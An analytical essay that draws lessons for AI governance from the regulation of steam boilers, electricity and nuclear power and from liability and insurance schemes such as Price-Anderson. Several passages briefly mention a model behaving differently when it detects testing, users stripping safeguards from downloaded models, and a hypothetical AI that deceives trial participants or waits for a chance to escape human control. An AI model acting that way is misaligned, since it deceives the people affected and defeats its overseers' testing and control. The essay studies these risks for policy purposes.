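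Fitch, in *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, explained boiler insurance to fellow insurance specialists around 1916. In the early days, an owner with two boilers and $4,000 of cover might pay $40 a year. Insurers spent about half of all premiums on inspection, and trying to save on it risked a much larger rise in claims. From 1906 to 1915 inspectors found almost 1.7 million defects, of which about 184,000 were dangerous. In 1915 alone they found 1,489 overloaded safety valves and 40 boilers with no pressure gauge.

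Yet the national toll did not fall. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* reports that Hartford counted 170 explosions and 259 deaths in 1880. The engineering manual *Steam* gives 198 explosions for 1887 and a similar average for the previous ten years. The number of boilers was growing quickly, however, so the risk per boiler probably fell, even as typical pressures rose from 30 psi in 1850 to 80 in 1890. The risk was still high, since about 100,000 boilers were in service by 1890 and some 200 exploded each year, or roughly one in 500.

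Inspection could also miss a dangerous boiler. American Machinist described a well-made, well-kept boiler that exploded at its usual 90 psi and killed a Hartford inspector who had been in the room for less than five minutes. Fitch thought the largest disasters were impossible to predict from past losses, and compared them to earthquakes. Insurers could do no more than inspect as well as possible and share the largest risks with other insurers.

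### The Grover explosion and the boiler code

On March 10, 1905, an old backup boiler exploded at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. It shot up through three floors and the roof, and the building collapsed and burned. The disaster killed 58 people and injured 117. No state had a legal code for boilers at the time, according to ASME's *140 Years and Counting*. Massachusetts then set up a board to write a code, which included pressure limits for different kinds of boiler and requirements for parts such as rivets. Ohio followed after an explosion at Canton in 1910.

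A manufacturer that sold in several states now faced different rules in each. ASME responded with a model code, whose 114-page 1914 edition was published in 1915. Some manufacturers opposed its pressure limits, and several railway managers wanted separate rules for locomotives. John C. Parker, a Philadelphia engineer, called the code propaganda for "state control of boiler design" and accused ASME of trying to sabotage his company. The code had no legal force until a state adopted it. Most states eventually did, and the National Board, an association of state inspectors, promoted "one code, one inspector, and one stamp" so that a boiler approved in one state could be sold in the next. Adoption was slow, and the National Board Bulletin (2005) was still pressing for a boiler law in South Carolina.

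ASME's history gives no count of explosions after the code, so the code's effect is harder to judge than the 1852 law's. Factories were replacing their own steam engines with electric motors in those years, and new compensation laws gave employers another reason to prevent accidents. The best evidence from the time concerns locomotives. Shortly before Fitch wrote, federal regulators had taken control of the design, construction and inspection of locomotive boilers, and he saw a noticeable drop in explosions within a year or two.

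### Why one part was enough

None of these rules required an official to approve what people did with steam. An inspector checked the same things in a sawmill as in a laundry, and nobody needed a new permit to run a new kind of machine. ASME's current code applies to both food production and nuclear power, according to Invention & Technology. The rules therefore put little burden on harmless uses.

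Regulating boilers worked because explosions were frequent and the damage was local. With one explosion per 500 boilers a year, people could see within a few years whether a rule helped. Even the boilers that Fitch mentions flying half a mile destroyed only a factory and its surroundings, and the rest of the country could learn from the accident.

Engineers also came to understand why boilers burst. For a thin cylinder, the stress in the metal is

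stress = (pressure × diameter) / (2 × thickness)

A typical boiler on the western rivers was 42 inches across and made of quarter-inch iron. At 110 psi, the stress in the iron was 110 × 42 / 0.5, or 9,240 psi. Good wrought iron broke at around 50,000 psi, and at less along the riveted seams. If rust ate away half the thickness, the stress doubled. An inspector could look for rust, then use the pressure test to check for anything he had missed.

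Knowledge alone achieved little, since Congress had the Franklin Institute's findings for 16 years before it used them. Mashaw credits most of the improvement in 1852 to salaried inspectors who could refuse a licence and write new rules. Their board also avoided favouring particular inventors. When it recommended a patented safety device, it made clear that any other device that worked as well was acceptable.

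### Electricity

Early electrical safety followed much the same pattern. Fire insurers in New York published wiring rules in 1881 and charged less for buildings that met them. In 1897 insurers, engineers and manufacturers combined the various rulebooks into a National Electrical Code. The following year Underwriters Laboratories, which the insurers had set up to test equipment, published a list of approved fittings. A householder with approved wiring and a fuse could plug in whatever he liked. State commissions regulated the prices and service of the companies that supplied electricity, but mostly did not regulate their customers.

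Companies tried to use safety rules against their rivals. After a series of deaths from overhead wires in New York in the late 1880s, Thomas Edison, whose company sold direct current, called for a ban on the alternating current that his competitors sold. High-voltage wires of either kind could kill, and the city dealt with that hazard by putting the wires underground.

Wiring codes could not prevent large blackouts, because a grid can fail even when its parts work as designed. On November 9, 1965, a protective relay near Niagara Falls disconnected an overloaded line, as it was set to do. The power shifted to neighbouring lines, which disconnected in turn, and within minutes about 30 million people in the United States and Canada had no electricity. Preventing this takes rules for the whole system, such as requirements for spare capacity and coordination between companies. Congress did not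 provide for mandatory standards of that kind until 2005, after another blackout had affected some 50 million people.

### Whether an AI model has a part to test

Long before today's AI, *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software* (Leveson, 1994) compared early boilers with the software that was starting to control dangerous machinery. Leveson hoped that engineers would learn from the mistakes made with boilers instead of repeating them.

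Like a boiler, an AI model is a single component with many uses. A hospital, a bank and a school may all rent the same model, so a test before release covers all three, as well as uses that no official has imagined. Testers can also add a safety margin, as the inspectors of 1852 did. They can switch off the model's safeguards and give experts several weeks to try to get its help in making a pathogen. If the experts fail, a less skilled user with the safeguards on probably will too. Some jurisdictions now require developers of the most capable models to evaluate them for such dangers.

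A boiler bursts when the stress exceeds the strength of the metal, whatever the steam is for. AI models have no comparable quantity that determines when they fail. Testing whether a model helps with pathogens reveals little about whether it helps with fraud or hacking, and it is hard to say which answers count as failures when the same answer can have both legitimate and harmful uses. An engineer can calculate a boiler's bursting pressure from its diameter and thickness, but no one can yet calculate from a model's parameters what it will do in a new situation. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

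Sampling does not solve this. If a model gives no dangerous answers to 3,000 test questions, the rule of three still allows a rate of 1 in 1,000. With ten million similar questions a day, that could mean 10,000 dangerous answers daily. And while ten thousand boilers of the same design rust separately, ten thousand copies of a model share every flaw. (They can also share a repair, if the developer still controls them.)

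Testing a model with its safeguards off seems to me the closest equivalent to a boiler's pressure test, but it can clear only models that fail to do the dangerous thing. Once a model can do it, safety depends on the safeguards, which are more like the locked valve of 1852 than the boiler itself. They work only as long as someone keeps users from removing them, which nobody can do once anyone can download the model.

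The example of electricity suggests regulating a different part of an AI system, the limits on what it can do. A fuse cuts off excess current whatever caused it, and a cap on an AI agent's spending or a limit on which computers it can reach works in much the same way. Such limits can be tested one at a time, without understanding the model. They offer no protection when the model's answer is itself harmful, such as instructions for making a pathogen.

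## Nuclear technology, the strongest example of a contained industry

Anyone could buy a steam boiler that passed inspection, but until 1954 no private company in the United States could run a nuclear reactor commercially. Some people had expected nuclear energy to spread as widely as steam. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), the US regulator's own history, mentions a *Newsweek* article that imagined atomic cars, power plants for single homes and tiny generators wired into clothes. Most of these ideas would have failed under any law because radiation shielding is so heavy. Nuclear power instead became an industry of about 440 large reactors, few enough for governments to watch each one.

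### From state monopoly to licensed reactors

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) ownership of all fissionable material, whose atoms can split and release energy. The AEC also controlled the technical information. The Act even barred Americans from exchanging information about industrial uses of atomic energy with other countries (Vermeer, 2024, *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*).

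Congress gave up the monopoly in 1954, largely because officials feared that the Soviet Union would overtake the United States in civilian nuclear power. A second Atomic Energy Act let private companies build and run reactors under licence, while the government continued to own the fuel and lend it to them for another decade.

A company needed the AEC's approval twice. It first submitted a safety analysis covering the site, the design and the operating plan. The AEC's staff and a panel of outside experts reviewed the analysis separately, and the commissioners decided whether to grant a construction permit. When the plant was complete, the company needed a licence to load fuel and start up. Engineers had not yet settled on one type of reactor, so the AEC judged each application on its own. It also granted permits before designs were final, provided it had "reasonable assurance" that the plant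 would be safe. This let companies start building sooner, but they might have to change the design after pouring the concrete.

The AEC also had to promote nuclear power, which conflicted with regulating it. In 1955 one commissioner, Willard Libby, worried that the technology would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". The next year the AEC let a group of utilities build an experimental reactor on Lake Erie despite the reservations of its own expert panel. (Some of that reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though nobody was hurt.) In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which capped what operators would owe after an accident. In 1974 it split up the AEC and gave responsibility for safety to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

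### How inspectors count bomb material

Licences do not stop a government from making bombs in its own plants. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which governments set up in 1957, checks for signs of this. These checks, known as safeguards, depend on the fact that a nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Only 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, so a bomb-maker has to concentrate it in an enrichment plant. Plutonium barely exists in nature but forms inside reactors, and extracting it means handling intensely radioactive spent fuel.

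The IAEA plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make a bomb. It also estimates how quickly a state could turn each type of nuclear material into metal bomb parts if everything else were ready.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from pure compounds, 1–3 months from spent fuel |
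| Highly enriched uranium (at least 20 percent uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | The same |
| Low enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | 3–12 months |

The IAEA (2025) aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month. The shorter the detection time, the more often inspectors need to visit.

IAEA Bulletin's *Safeguards* (2022) describes how inspectors check a site's accounts of its nuclear material against what is there. They may count spent fuel assemblies in a storage pond with a special camera, or check whether anyone has broken the seals on containers. IAEA cameras keep recording between visits. Inspectors also wipe surfaces with a cotton cloth to collect dust, in which laboratories can detect less than a trillionth of a gram of nuclear material. In 2021 about 280 inspectors spent 14,600 days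 in the field, or around 11 days for each of the 1,300 sites under safeguards.

Where a plant handles uranium or plutonium as powder or liquid, inspectors cannot simply count items. They calculate a balance:

unaccounted-for material = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

The amount of nuclear material on record rarely matches the measured amount exactly, because measurements have errors. If a plant extracts 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its measurements are off by 1 percent, 80 kg could go missing and look like measurement error. That is ten significant quantities, so inspectors at such plants also need seals and cameras.

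The IAEA's thresholds may also be too generous. Its threshold for plutonium is 8 kg, but the Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg. If the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect about twice as often, which it can't afford on its present budget.

Controlling the material has worked better than keeping secrets. Soviet spies at Los Alamos, where the United States designed its first bombs, passed on information that helped the Soviet Union build its own. Vermeer argues that governments concentrated on things they could monitor, such as fissionable material, weapons tests and missiles, because a leaked secret cannot be recovered. A spy can memorise a design, but extracting 25 kg of uranium-235 requires a processing plant and, even with perfect separation, 3.5 tonnes of natural uranium.

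In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) also credit nuclear containment to a sharp line between civil and military programmes, since power stations can run without bomb-grade uranium. I think they overstate how sharp the line is. Enriching uranium to the 5 percent that many reactors use takes more than two-thirds of the work needed to reach weapons grade, and the same centrifuges can do the rest. Inspectors therefore have to watch civil enrichment plants closely.

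### The Baruch Plan and the treaty that followed

The first American proposal for international control went much further than inspection. In March 1946 a group under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, with the physicist Robert Oppenheimer as its main technical adviser, proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's fissionable material and run the dangerous plants itself. According to a history from Y-12, a US nuclear weapons plant, the group had little faith in inspection, the method the IAEA uses today. If only the Authority could legally run such plants, any national plant would be a violation, and inspectors would not have to work out what each one was really for.

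The financier Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the United Nations that June. Violators would face punishment that no member of the Security Council could veto, and the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. It was also secretly building its own bomb, which it tested in 1949. The plan would have required it to stop while its rival still had a monopoly, so its refusal is not surprising.

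By the late 1960s both superpowers could destroy each other, and neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was an unequal bargain. The five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons could keep them, but promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The other members gave up nuclear weapons and accepted IAEA safeguards in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. The inequality still causes resentment, and members struggle to agree on much else. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) reports that the 2026 review conference ended in deadlock over Iran, the third in a row to break down over a regional dispute.

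### Nine nuclear states instead of 25

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that "15 or 20 or 25" countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. Vermeer says that ten countries have built or acquired them and that dozens more could have. The ten include South Africa, which dismantled its arsenal.

Safeguards are only part of the reason that more countries did not build nuclear weapons. West Germany and Japan had American protection, and the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon their programmes. But without inspections, each country would have had to trust its neighbours' promises not to build weapons.

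Several programmes escaped control. India's first test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Pakistan built centrifuges from designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands, and Khan's network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

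Iraq embarrassed the IAEA by hiding a weapons programme while inspectors were visiting the sites it had declared. The programme was discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, which requires states to report more of their nuclear activities and let inspectors into more places. The protocol applies only to states that accept it.

Inspectors can lose track of nuclear material when a government stops cooperating, as happened in Iran. Before Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA estimated that the country had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent. At that level, a significant quantity is about 42 kg (25 ÷ 0.6), so the stock amounted to more than ten significant quantities. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reports that inspectors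 had still not returned to the bombed sites by November 2026, and that Iran had not said what happened to the stock. The IAEA aims to detect a loss within one month, but it had been unable to check this stock for 17 months.

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, which Vermeer also counts as a success. However, by the rule of three, 81 years without nuclear war are compatible with a risk of almost 4 percent a year. Deterrence and luck may have mattered more than any control on nuclear material.

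### The accident record

Reactors have had accidents more often than the early regulators hoped. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 caused no detectable deaths. The Chernobyl explosion in 1986 killed about 30 people within months, and UN agencies later estimated that up to 4,000 of the most heavily exposed people might eventually die from the radiation. Other estimates are several times higher because they include people across Europe who received very small doses. Japan's government has linked one death to radiation from the 2011 Fukushima accident, but the evacuation contributed to more than 2,000.

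These three accidents wrecked five reactors in about 20,000 reactor-years worldwide, or one per 4,000 reactor-years. At that rate, the 440 reactors now running would lose one about every nine years. The NRC's benchmark for serious core damage is one per 10,000 reactor-years. The worldwide rate includes Chernobyl, whose design Western regulators would not have licensed, but the reactors at Three Mile Island and Fukushima were American designs licensed by national regulators.

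### Why American reactors became so expensive

Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus collected construction costs for 349 reactors in a 2016 study. They used "overnight" costs, which leave out interest, as if the plant were built in one night. In 2010 dollars, American reactors begun around 1967 cost roughly $600 to $900 per kilowatt of capacity. Those begun in the early 1970s and finished before the Three Mile Island accident cost about $1,800 to $2,500, and some still under construction at the time of the accident ended up costing more than $10,000.

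Delays added to the cost because interest accumulated during construction. Suppose a plant costs $5 billion before interest, the builder spends the money evenly and the interest rate is 8 percent. The total cost is about $6.1 billion if construction takes five years and $8.2 billion if it takes twelve.

The problem has not gone away. Two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia started up in 2023 and 2024, seven years late, and the project cost about $35 billion instead of $14 billion. Utilities in South Carolina abandoned a similar pair in 2017 after spending $9 billion. Europe has done no better with Flamanville 3 in France, which was due in 2012 and reached the grid in December 2024 at four times its original budget. In South Korea, by contrast, Lovering and colleagues found that costs fell over several decades. (Critics replied that the Korean figures came from the industry and that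 leaving out interest hides the cost of delay.)

The physicist Bernard Cohen blamed regulation for most of the American increase. In a 1990 book, he wrote that new requirements during the 1970s had increased the steel needed for a plant of a given size by 41 percent, the piping by 50 percent and the concrete by 27 percent. Rules also changed during construction, so crews had to tear out finished work. The two-step licence added another risk. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost about $6 billion and never entered commercial service, because local authorities refused to take part in evacuation planning.

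A 2020 study by Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues at MIT gives regulation a smaller role. They traced 72 percent of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 to indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings. Safety rules caused some of that increase, but so did poor productivity and design changes on site. Demand for electricity also grew much more slowly after 1973, and utilities cancelled about a hundred reactors, many before Three Mile Island.

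Costs varied more than fivefold among American reactors finished after 1979, although the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulated all of them. The Vogtle project used a newer procedure that combined the construction and operating licences before construction, yet it still ran late, partly because the builders started before the detailed design was complete. The NRC also contributed to the delay, because a new rule on aircraft impacts led to a redesign of the building around the reactor. I think changing the rules during construction did more damage than requiring a licence. South Korea also licenses its reactors, but it built the same designs repeatedly. In 2012 and 2013, however, investigators found forged safety certificates for South Korean reactor parts.

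### Deaths from the fuels burned instead

Not building a reactor can also cause deaths. Our World in Data, a research publication, estimates that coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, mainly through air pollution. Gas causes about 3 and nuclear power 0.03, including deaths from Chernobyl and Fukushima. A large reactor produces about 8 terawatt-hours a year. A rule that delays one for ten years would lead to about 2,000 deaths if coal fills the gap, or about 240 if gas does.

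Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented 1.84 million deaths worldwide between 1971 and 2009. When Germany began closing its reactors after Fukushima, coal replaced much of their output. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that this caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year.

It is much less clear how many such deaths regulation caused. Peter Lang calculated in 2017 that up to 9.5 million people might have been saved if nuclear power had kept spreading and getting cheaper as it did in the 1960s. His estimate assumes that the early trend would have lasted for decades, despite a slump in demand and the risk of accidents at far more reactors. But even if regulation caused only a tenth of the deaths Lang estimated, that would be far more than the 4,000 or fewer that UN agencies attribute to Chernobyl. Regulators had little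 reason to consider these deaths, because people would blame them for a meltdown but not for coal smoke.

### What AI researchers take from nuclear history

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 studies that use nuclear history to make recommendations about AI. The studies about the early nuclear years mostly offer warnings. In one, the philosopher Toby Ord concludes from the Soviet spying that AI developers cannot count on secrecy for a safe lead, so they should not put off safety research until just before they build very powerful systems. In another, Boudreaux and colleagues take the failure of the Baruch Plan as a sign that rivals will reject any agreement that locks in one country's advantage.

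Studies of international security borrow more directly from nuclear policy. Hendrycks and colleagues adapt nuclear deterrence into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which countries don't seek dominance through AI because their rivals could sabotage the attempt. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposes that countries regulate advanced AI at home, share its benefits, and restrict the supply of key inputs to countries that don't join. These inputs are mainly advanced chips, which several studies treat as AI's nearest equivalent to uranium.

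Many studies consider an IAEA for AI, but most express doubt that anyone could copy the agency directly. Hatz finds more optimism in the work on domestic safety. That work recommends that developers show their risks are below a set threshold before going ahead, that a single regulator with technical expertise oversee them, and that they report accidents and near misses. Her summary omits what happened to the cost of reactors, which seems to me a serious gap.

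The usual objection to the nuclear comparison is that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, is a general-purpose technology. Klyman and Piliero point to AI's dual use, the ease of copying a released model, and the number of private firms developing AI. Companies produced 51 notable AI models in 2023, while governments produced two. They would rather limit what countries do with AI, much as a US–Soviet agreement limited dangerous manoeuvres at sea without restricting the ships.

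Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful even when the technologies differ. Nuclear strategy gives researchers precise terms for describing rivalry, and bold proposals like the Baruch Plan make it easier to discuss ambitious ones today. The differences can also be instructive. If inspection worked because inspectors could weigh plutonium, anyone who proposes inspecting AI must say what inspectors would measure instead.

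Her reply is a good argument for studying nuclear history, but a weaker one for copying nuclear institutions. She also left out papers that made no recommendations for AI, so her sample probably favours researchers who already found the comparison useful. Of the studies she covers, Mauricio Baker's makes the strongest case for borrowing a nuclear method. He argues that verifying an AI treaty could become about as manageable as verifying nuclear treaties, provided governments focus on chips and develop the methods in advance.

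## Liability and insurance when the damage exceeds what a firm can pay

Licences and inspections do not settle who pays when a reactor fails. In the 1950s private insurers would not cover the worst accident that experts could describe, and utilities would not build reactors without insurance. Congress responded by passing the Price-Anderson Act. Several writers now take the Act as a model for AI because ordinary liability fails for both technologies when the damage exceeds what a firm can pay.

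### How liability deters, and why it weakens in the tail

Suppose a bakery's vans have a 10 percent chance each year of a crash that does $100,000 of damage to other people, so the expected damage is $10,000 a year. Better brakes would cost $3,000 a year and halve the risk, which saves $5,000, so a bakery that must pay for its crashes will buy them without being ordered to. Under strict liability, the bakery pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful, so it weighs these costs itself. Under negligence, the more common rule, it pays only if a court finds it careless, which roughly means that it skipped a precaution costing less than the harm it would have prevented.

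Lawyers call a firm "judgment-proof" if it cannot pay for the damage it causes. Suppose a firm worth $10 billion has a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. Society's expected loss is $1 billion a year. The firm cannot lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is $10 million a year, and it has reason to spend only 1 percent of what safety is worth to society. If a measure cost $50 million a year and halved the risk, it would save society $500 million a year but the firm $5 million, so the firm would turn it down.

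Liability for smaller disasters has already pushed a large firm into bankruptcy. The Californian utility PG&E filed in 2019, facing an estimated $30 billion in wildfire claims. It settled with individual victims for $13.5 billion, half of it in its own shares. Larger firms have more to lose, but a company can move its dangerous work into a subsidiary that owns very little. The economists Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins estimated in 1990 that attempts to escape liability for long-term hazards had raised the number of small American corporations by about 20 percent between 1967 and 1980.

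Victims must also prove that the defendant caused the harm, even under strict liability, which spares them from proving carelessness. This can be hard if, for example, someone who made a pathogen consulted two AI models, a textbook and a former colleague. The legal scholar Anat Lior, quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), thinks courts can often establish fault without looking inside a model, since a self-driving car running a red light is evidence enough. This approach works less well when there is no obvious failure, such as when a model correctly answers a chemistry question.

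The worst catastrophes may destroy the legal system, leaving no court to hear claims. A firm's expected liability for a catastrophe that does so is zero, however large an award the law allows.

### The layers of the Price-Anderson Act

Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) sets out how the United States pays for damage to the public from a reactor accident.

| Layer | Who pays | Amount per accident |
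|---|---|---|
| Site insurance | Private insurers | $500 million |
| Industry pool | All reactor owners, up to $158 million per reactor | $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners, 5 percent more | About $0.75 billion |
| Anything above $16.3 billion | Congress decides | No set amount |

According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, the pool covers the 94 reactors in operation and a closed one at San Onofre in California that still takes part. Owners pay in only after an accident, and no more than $24.7 million per reactor a year, so victims could wait almost seven years for the last of the money. After a severe release, owners give up most of their legal defences. Other American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents because this system covers them.

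The largest payout so far followed the Three Mile Island accident, when insurance adjusters gave evacuated families money for living expenses. Claims and legal costs came to about $71 million, well within the first layer, and no accident has drawn on the industry pool.

Damage to the public from the Fukushima accident exceeded $90 billion, well above the $47.8 billion liability limit that would apply to an American accident involving three reactors at one site. European arrangements provide less. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), a study of liability for cross-border AI harm, lists the layers of the Paris Convention, an international agreement on nuclear liability, as at least €700 million, €500 million and €300 million, or €1.5 billion in all.

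### Whether the cap is a subsidy

Critics argue that without the liability cap, owners would have to buy far more insurance. The Congressional Budget Office measures this subsidy as the difference between the premium for full cover and the premium for cover up to the cap, and puts it at less than 1 percent of the cost of power from a new plant. Other estimates vary more than tenfold. Grist, an environmental magazine, gives a figure of $30 million per reactor a year in 1991 dollars, which it attributes to the US Energy Information Administration. *Quantifying the Price-Anderson "subsidy"*, a post on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights, cites $2.3 million. For a large reactor producing 8 terawatt-hours a year, these figures work out to about 0.4 cents and 0.03 cents per kilowatt-hour.

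The estimates vary because nobody knows how likely the largest accidents are. If an accident would cause $100 billion in damage above the cap and has a 1 in 10,000 chance per reactor each year, the expected uncovered damage is $10 million per reactor per year. If the chance is 1 in a million, it is $100,000.

Supporters reply that the Act gives victims a dependable source of money without years of litigation. It may well also give them more than unlimited liability would, because a single utility facing unlimited claims might go bankrupt long before it had paid $16.3 billion.

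The Act is less effective as a deterrent. After an accident that used up all the layers, the owner of the reactor at fault would contribute about $166 million to the pool, which is about 1 percent of the total and the same as every other reactor's share. As the economist Anthony Heyes put it, the Act largely removed liability for off-site damage from individual operators. They still have strong reasons to be careful, because an accident would destroy an expensive plant and the regulator can shut down a badly run one. Owners also have a reason to watch each other, since they all pay for anyone's accident.

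### Trout's proposal for AI developers

Cristian Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes a similar system for the developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. It would apply to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The developer would be strictly and exclusively liable, so nobody else would owe the victims anything. Its liability would be capped well above what it could pay itself, and it would have to carry insurance for it.

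Trout suggests that raising the cap much beyond about $200 billion would make developers scale back their work without making them more careful. If the $10 billion firm had to insure itself up to that amount, a premium matching the risk would be 0.1 percent of $200 billion, or $200 million a year. The safety measure it rejected before, which cost $50 million and halved the risk, would save it $100 million in premiums, so the firm would buy it even though it would still bear only a fifth of society's expected loss.

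Another reason to make insurance compulsory is that when several developers estimate the same uncertain risk, the one that underestimates it most is likely to build fastest and do best, at least until something goes wrong. Compulsory insurance makes each developer pay a premium based on an outsider's estimate of the risk instead of relying on its own.

But the insurer must be able to tell that the risk has halved, and claims records couldn't show that for such a rare event. Trout expects insurers to model the causes of accidents, inspect developers and fund safety research. Competing insurers tend to neglect safety research because their rivals benefit from it too. Trout thinks catastrophic AI risk would be different because insurers would have to pool their money to cover it at all, as they do for nuclear liability.

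The nuclear industry gives some support for this. American Nuclear Insurers, the only pool that sells the first layer of cover, sends engineers to inspect plants. The industry also inspects itself through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. When one utility ignored its warnings, the institute took them to the utility's board and the regulator, and the two top executives lost their jobs. But these inspectors know how pumps and valves fail, while AI insurers would start without comparable engineering knowledge. Trout does not claim that AI insurers could replace regulators.

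### What insurers did in 2025 and 2026

The $200 billion in Trout's example is 400 times the most cover that insurers will sell for a nuclear site. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, though one person familiar with the matter put the amount much lower. Even $300 million is 0.03 percent of $1 trillion. OpenAI was also considering setting aside investors' money to pay claims itself.

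Other insurers tried to stop covering AI risks that their policies might already include by accident. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities from some policies, although AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions yet. Berkley's wording for some policies excluded claims arising from any use of AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for much of the American industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

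Insurers mainly fear many losses at once, since all copies of a model share its flaws. An executive at the broker Aon said that insurers could absorb a $400 million loss at one company, but not a mistake by one AI provider that caused losses at 10,000 companies.

The new AI exclusions resemble those for nuclear accidents, but homeowners whose policies exclude reactor accidents can claim under the Price-Anderson Act. No similar scheme exists for AI, so a company whose policy excludes it has to find other cover or sue the developer.

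A few specialists have started selling insurance for AI failures. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering policies, underwritten at Lloyd's of London, that pay when an AI system performs worse than it did in testing. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched the same year, combines insurance with a safety standard and audits, much as boiler insurers combined insurance with inspections. These policies suit small failures, such as a chatbot misquoting prices, but nobody has shown that the same approach can work for a catastrophe.

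### Weil's proposal for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel Weil says he believes most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large for any firm or insurer to pay for. Since courts cannot collect damages after such a disaster, he wants them to collect earlier. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that reveals a risk of catastrophe, the developer would owe punitive damages reflecting that risk, in addition to compensation for the smaller harm.

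Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* illustrates the idea with an AI system that runs a drug trial and deceives people into taking part. Some of them suffer serious harm. A more patient system might have behaved well until it had a chance to escape human control. If the developer only had to compensate the trial's victims, it would pay nothing for having taken the larger risk of such an escape.

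The size of the award depends on how often near misses happen:

punitive award = yearly expected harm that the firm could never pay for / expected near misses per year

For the $10 billion firm, the numerator is 0.1 percent of $990 billion, or $990 million. If the firm has a 10 percent chance of a near miss each year, the award for each should be $9.9 billion, nearly everything the firm owns. If the chance is 1 percent, the award should be $99 billion, and the firm is judgment-proof again. In this example, the proposal works only if near misses are at least a hundred times as common as catastrophes. In an analysis for LawAI, a legal research institute, Weil accepts that liability works poorly for uninsurable risks that give no warning.

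A court would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. If it put the chance at 0.01 percent instead of 0.1 percent, the award would fall from $9.9 billion to $990 million. American law allows neither sum if the near miss itself did only $20 million of damage, because in 2003 the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. Weil's essay *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* names the limits on punitive damages and the requirement that victims prove negligence as the two main failings of current law.

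Readers of the essay raised another problem, that a developer might train away the small failures that lead to lawsuits and leave the larger danger untouched. One proposal in that discussion is to base damages on how closely each kind of small harm correlates with the catastrophic risk, so that developers gain little by fixing only the small failures. That correlation may be as hard to estimate as the risk itself.

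Weil would supplement punitive damages with strict liability and compulsory insurance, with the required coverage increasing with a model's dangerous capabilities. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think that lawsuits should mostly fill gaps until governments have proper regulation. Weil (2024) disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, arguing that liability directly addresses the risks developers impose on everyone else.

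### When someone else has altered the model

Suppose a developer publishes a model for anyone to download. A start-up removes the safeguards, and one of its customers uses the modified model to shut down a power grid.

Under Trout's exclusive liability, only the developer would have to compensate the victims. Price-Anderson treats reactor operators similarly, even in cases of theft and sabotage, which makes sense because the operator guards the site. A developer that rents out its model has similar control, since it can monitor accounts and block a dangerous customer, but it can do neither once it has published the model. The start-up would pay nothing under this rule, even though it was the only firm that could have left the safeguards in place.

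Trout prefers developer liability partly because research suggests that users can do less to prevent harm as models become more autonomous. This is a good argument when a model misbehaves on its own, but not when a person has deliberately disabled its safeguards. Making the start-up liable as well would give it a reason to be careful, but a limited one, because it can't lose more than its assets, which might be worth very little.

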